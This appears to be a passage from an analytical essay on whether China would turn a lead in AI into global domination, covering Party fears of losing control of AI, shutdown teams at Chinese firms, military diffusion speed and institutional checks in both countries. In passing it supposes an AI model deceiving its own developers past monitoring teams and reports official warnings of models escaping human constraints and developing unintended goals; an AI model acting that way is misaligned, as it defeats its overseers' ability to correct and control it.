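Every rising power has reason to look harmless. Anyone who treated good behaviour as a disguise for that reason would have condemned the United States in 1890 and would condemn India today.

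China signed a treaty giving Kazakhstan most of the land they disputed. This is some evidence that it doesn't secretly mean to rule Central Asia, because the treaty would make any later claim harder to defend. Large plans also require many people to know about them, and the Party could not keep even its camps in Xinjiang secret. The absence of any leaked plan for governing foreign countries is therefore modest evidence that no such plan exists. It would be weaker evidence in future if AI did the planning and fewer people had to know.

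### A Party that fears losing control of AI

China's domestic record also supports a much more hopeful forecast. The Communist Party does not tolerate independent churches or trade unions, so it may not tolerate an AI it can't control.

Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that he believes China's leadership is very afraid that somebody, perhaps even inside the Party, will use AI to usurp its power. He cited a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of cybersecurity, who said that China could not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were. Shih expects the leadership to place people in government agencies and companies whose job is to stop the AI if necessary.

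Patel objected that Beijing had so far welcomed better AI. After DeepSeek's success, Chinese technology companies rushed to adopt its model, and Xi met its founder and called for faster progress. Shih agreed that the state would invest heavily in AI and help DeepSeek find chips. But he was "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters could shut its AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this.

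There is good evidence that the Party will hurt its own companies to keep control. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which was due to raise more than $34 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. It is less clear that the Party's controls would stop dangerous AI. When Patel asked what would make someone shut an AI down, Shih gave the example of one producing Falun Gong material faster than the censors could remove it. A team watching for banned images might not notice a model that was deceiving its own developers.

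The Party's press has since begun to discuss that danger. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay, *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (16 November), adds that AI might develop unintended goals during an intelligence explosion, and might even threaten human survival.

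The essay's remedies are much milder than its warning. *Qiushi*'s *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), which is part of the essay, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. Because governments distrust one another, it proposes that they first cooperate on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This might build trust, but it would not stop a model that had escaped.

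Other official publications give different impressions. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discusses the dangers of superintelligence with a *People's Daily* commentator. China Daily's version of the interview ends by advising countries to slow down a bit and lay a foundation for safety. Yet Yang Jianlei's *The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?* (2026), published in *Red Flag Manuscripts* in June, describes AI as a tool without a will of its own. Yang warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes, and wants China to move from following in AI to leading.

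China also has an interest in calling for caution, because it is behind in AI and a general slowdown would hurt the leader most. Qing Yuan blames "individual countries" for repeated export controls and exclusive clubs, which is clearly aimed at Washington. The fear behind the calls for caution may still be sincere, as Anthropic's may be.

Even if the Party sincerely feared losing control of AI, it wouldn't necessarily show restraint towards other countries. It could shelve an uncontrollable AI and still use one that it could control to attack foreign power grids. Fear might even cause aggression. If Beijing believed that an American system was about to escape, or to give Washington the means to overthrow the Party, it would have a security motive for sabotaging American data centres. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei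 wants.

The fear makes an agreement on AI more plausible, but Americans disagree about how far to rely on that. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause American AI research to show China that Washington was serious, try hard to negotiate a slowdown, and resume only if the Party seemed determined to race regardless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for AI incidents.

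China's response to such an offer would also be evidence of its aims. If its leaders mainly feared uncontrolled AI, they would have good reason to accept limits that inspectors could check and that also bound the United States. They would be more likely to refuse or cheat if they were set on dominance, although they might also refuse simply because they distrusted Washington.

### How fast a lead in AI becomes power

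Anthropic claims that once an AI model gains a new military capability, the government that controls the model can field that capability "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding disputes this in ChinAI. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they took a long time to spread through economies and armies. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where developers now build and test equipment that quickly. But Ding thinks people have exaggerated how much AI has changed drones.

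He also doubts that China would be especially quick. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate, and he finds China well behind the United States at sharing technology, facilities and staff between industry and the military.

Ding accepts that AI might spread faster than electricity if it could improve itself. But he points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing conditions in which AI agents could work reliably. An army would have to make such adjustments on an enormous scale. One reader replied to ChinAI that Ding was too dismissive of the chance of rapid, massive improvement.

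Events since Ding wrote in late May 2026 have strengthened that reply. By September, Amodei reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build newer AI systems. Faster invention doesn't guarantee equally fast adoption, though, because armies still have to buy equipment, train people to use it and decide when to trust it.

How much this matters depends on the weapon. A model that is good at hacking can attack foreign networks from a data centre as soon as it is ready. Anthropic claims that the Party would have first access to such a model if a Chinese company built it. Ding sees some validity in this claim because Chinese companies may have to report software flaws to the government, although the rules are unclear. Occupying Japan with drones, however, would take factories, ships and supplies as well as excellent designs.

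Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But those Marines depended on an industrial economy that could make rifles, landing craft and aircraft in huge numbers. China has such an economy, so if AI could direct its factories well, China might turn a lead in AI into weapons faster than the United States could with a lead of the same length.

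Ding's timetable would also give other countries longer to find out what Beijing wants. Over a decade or more, they could see whether its demands grew with its power, and form alliances if so. If the change took months, they would have to rely on the evidence they have now. Bauschard also questions the assumption that, in the fastest scenarios, the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories and alliances irrelevant, and the same question applies to the Party's control of such an AI.

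### Who could stop Beijing or Washington

If either country did gain overwhelming power, its own institutions would be among the few remaining restraints on it. They differ a great deal:

| Possible check | Washington | Beijing | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Congress controls military spending and ended US combat in Indochina in 1973 | The full legislature has never voted down a bill | A fast or secret operation could be over before a vote |
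| Voters and the press | Presidents face elections and critical reporting | The Party controls the press and allows no competitive national elections | Wars without casualties arouse less opposition |
| Other leaders | Congress can impeach a president, and cabinet members can resign in protest | Senior colleagues could in theory remove Xi | A leader would need fewer people's cooperation |
| Soldiers and officials | They have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders | The army answers to the Party | Machines might obey any order |

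The American checks are much stronger, but many of them protect Americans rather than people abroad. Amodei writes that democracies normally have safeguards against their armies and intelligence agencies turning on their own people. In June he proposed giving courts or a legal panel an off switch for fully autonomous weapons. He would also ban these weapons within the United States but sees a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries. An off switch could stop an unjust war abroad if judges were willing to use it, but American courts usually leave decisions about war to the president and Congress.

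Congress has less influence when few Americans are in danger. A 1973 law requires presidents to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya didn't count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. A president could make the same argument more easily about a war fought by drones.

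Checks can also work as designed and still fail to protect foreigners, as they did when British voters backed Palmerston's war with China. In February 1899, after a long public debate, the US Senate approved the treaty that annexed the Philippines by 57 votes to 27, one more than it needed. Filipinos had no vote, and they were already fighting American troops.

In Beijing, almost any check on Xi would have to come from the people around him. Such people can matter in a one-party state, as they did in 1964, when Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev partly because they thought him reckless abroad. But Xi chairs the commission that commands the armed forces, and Shih told Patel that Xi had been purging some of the generals he once promoted. Fear of failure may restrain Xi more than his colleagues do, and a large lead in AI would reduce that fear.

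People in Jakarta or Nairobi can't vote in the United States or China. They have reason to prefer an American lead in AI to a Chinese one, because American institutions make it more likely that somebody would stop or reverse an abuse of power. But they would still depend on a foreign government's restraint, because their own governments couldn't resist a country with such a large lead.
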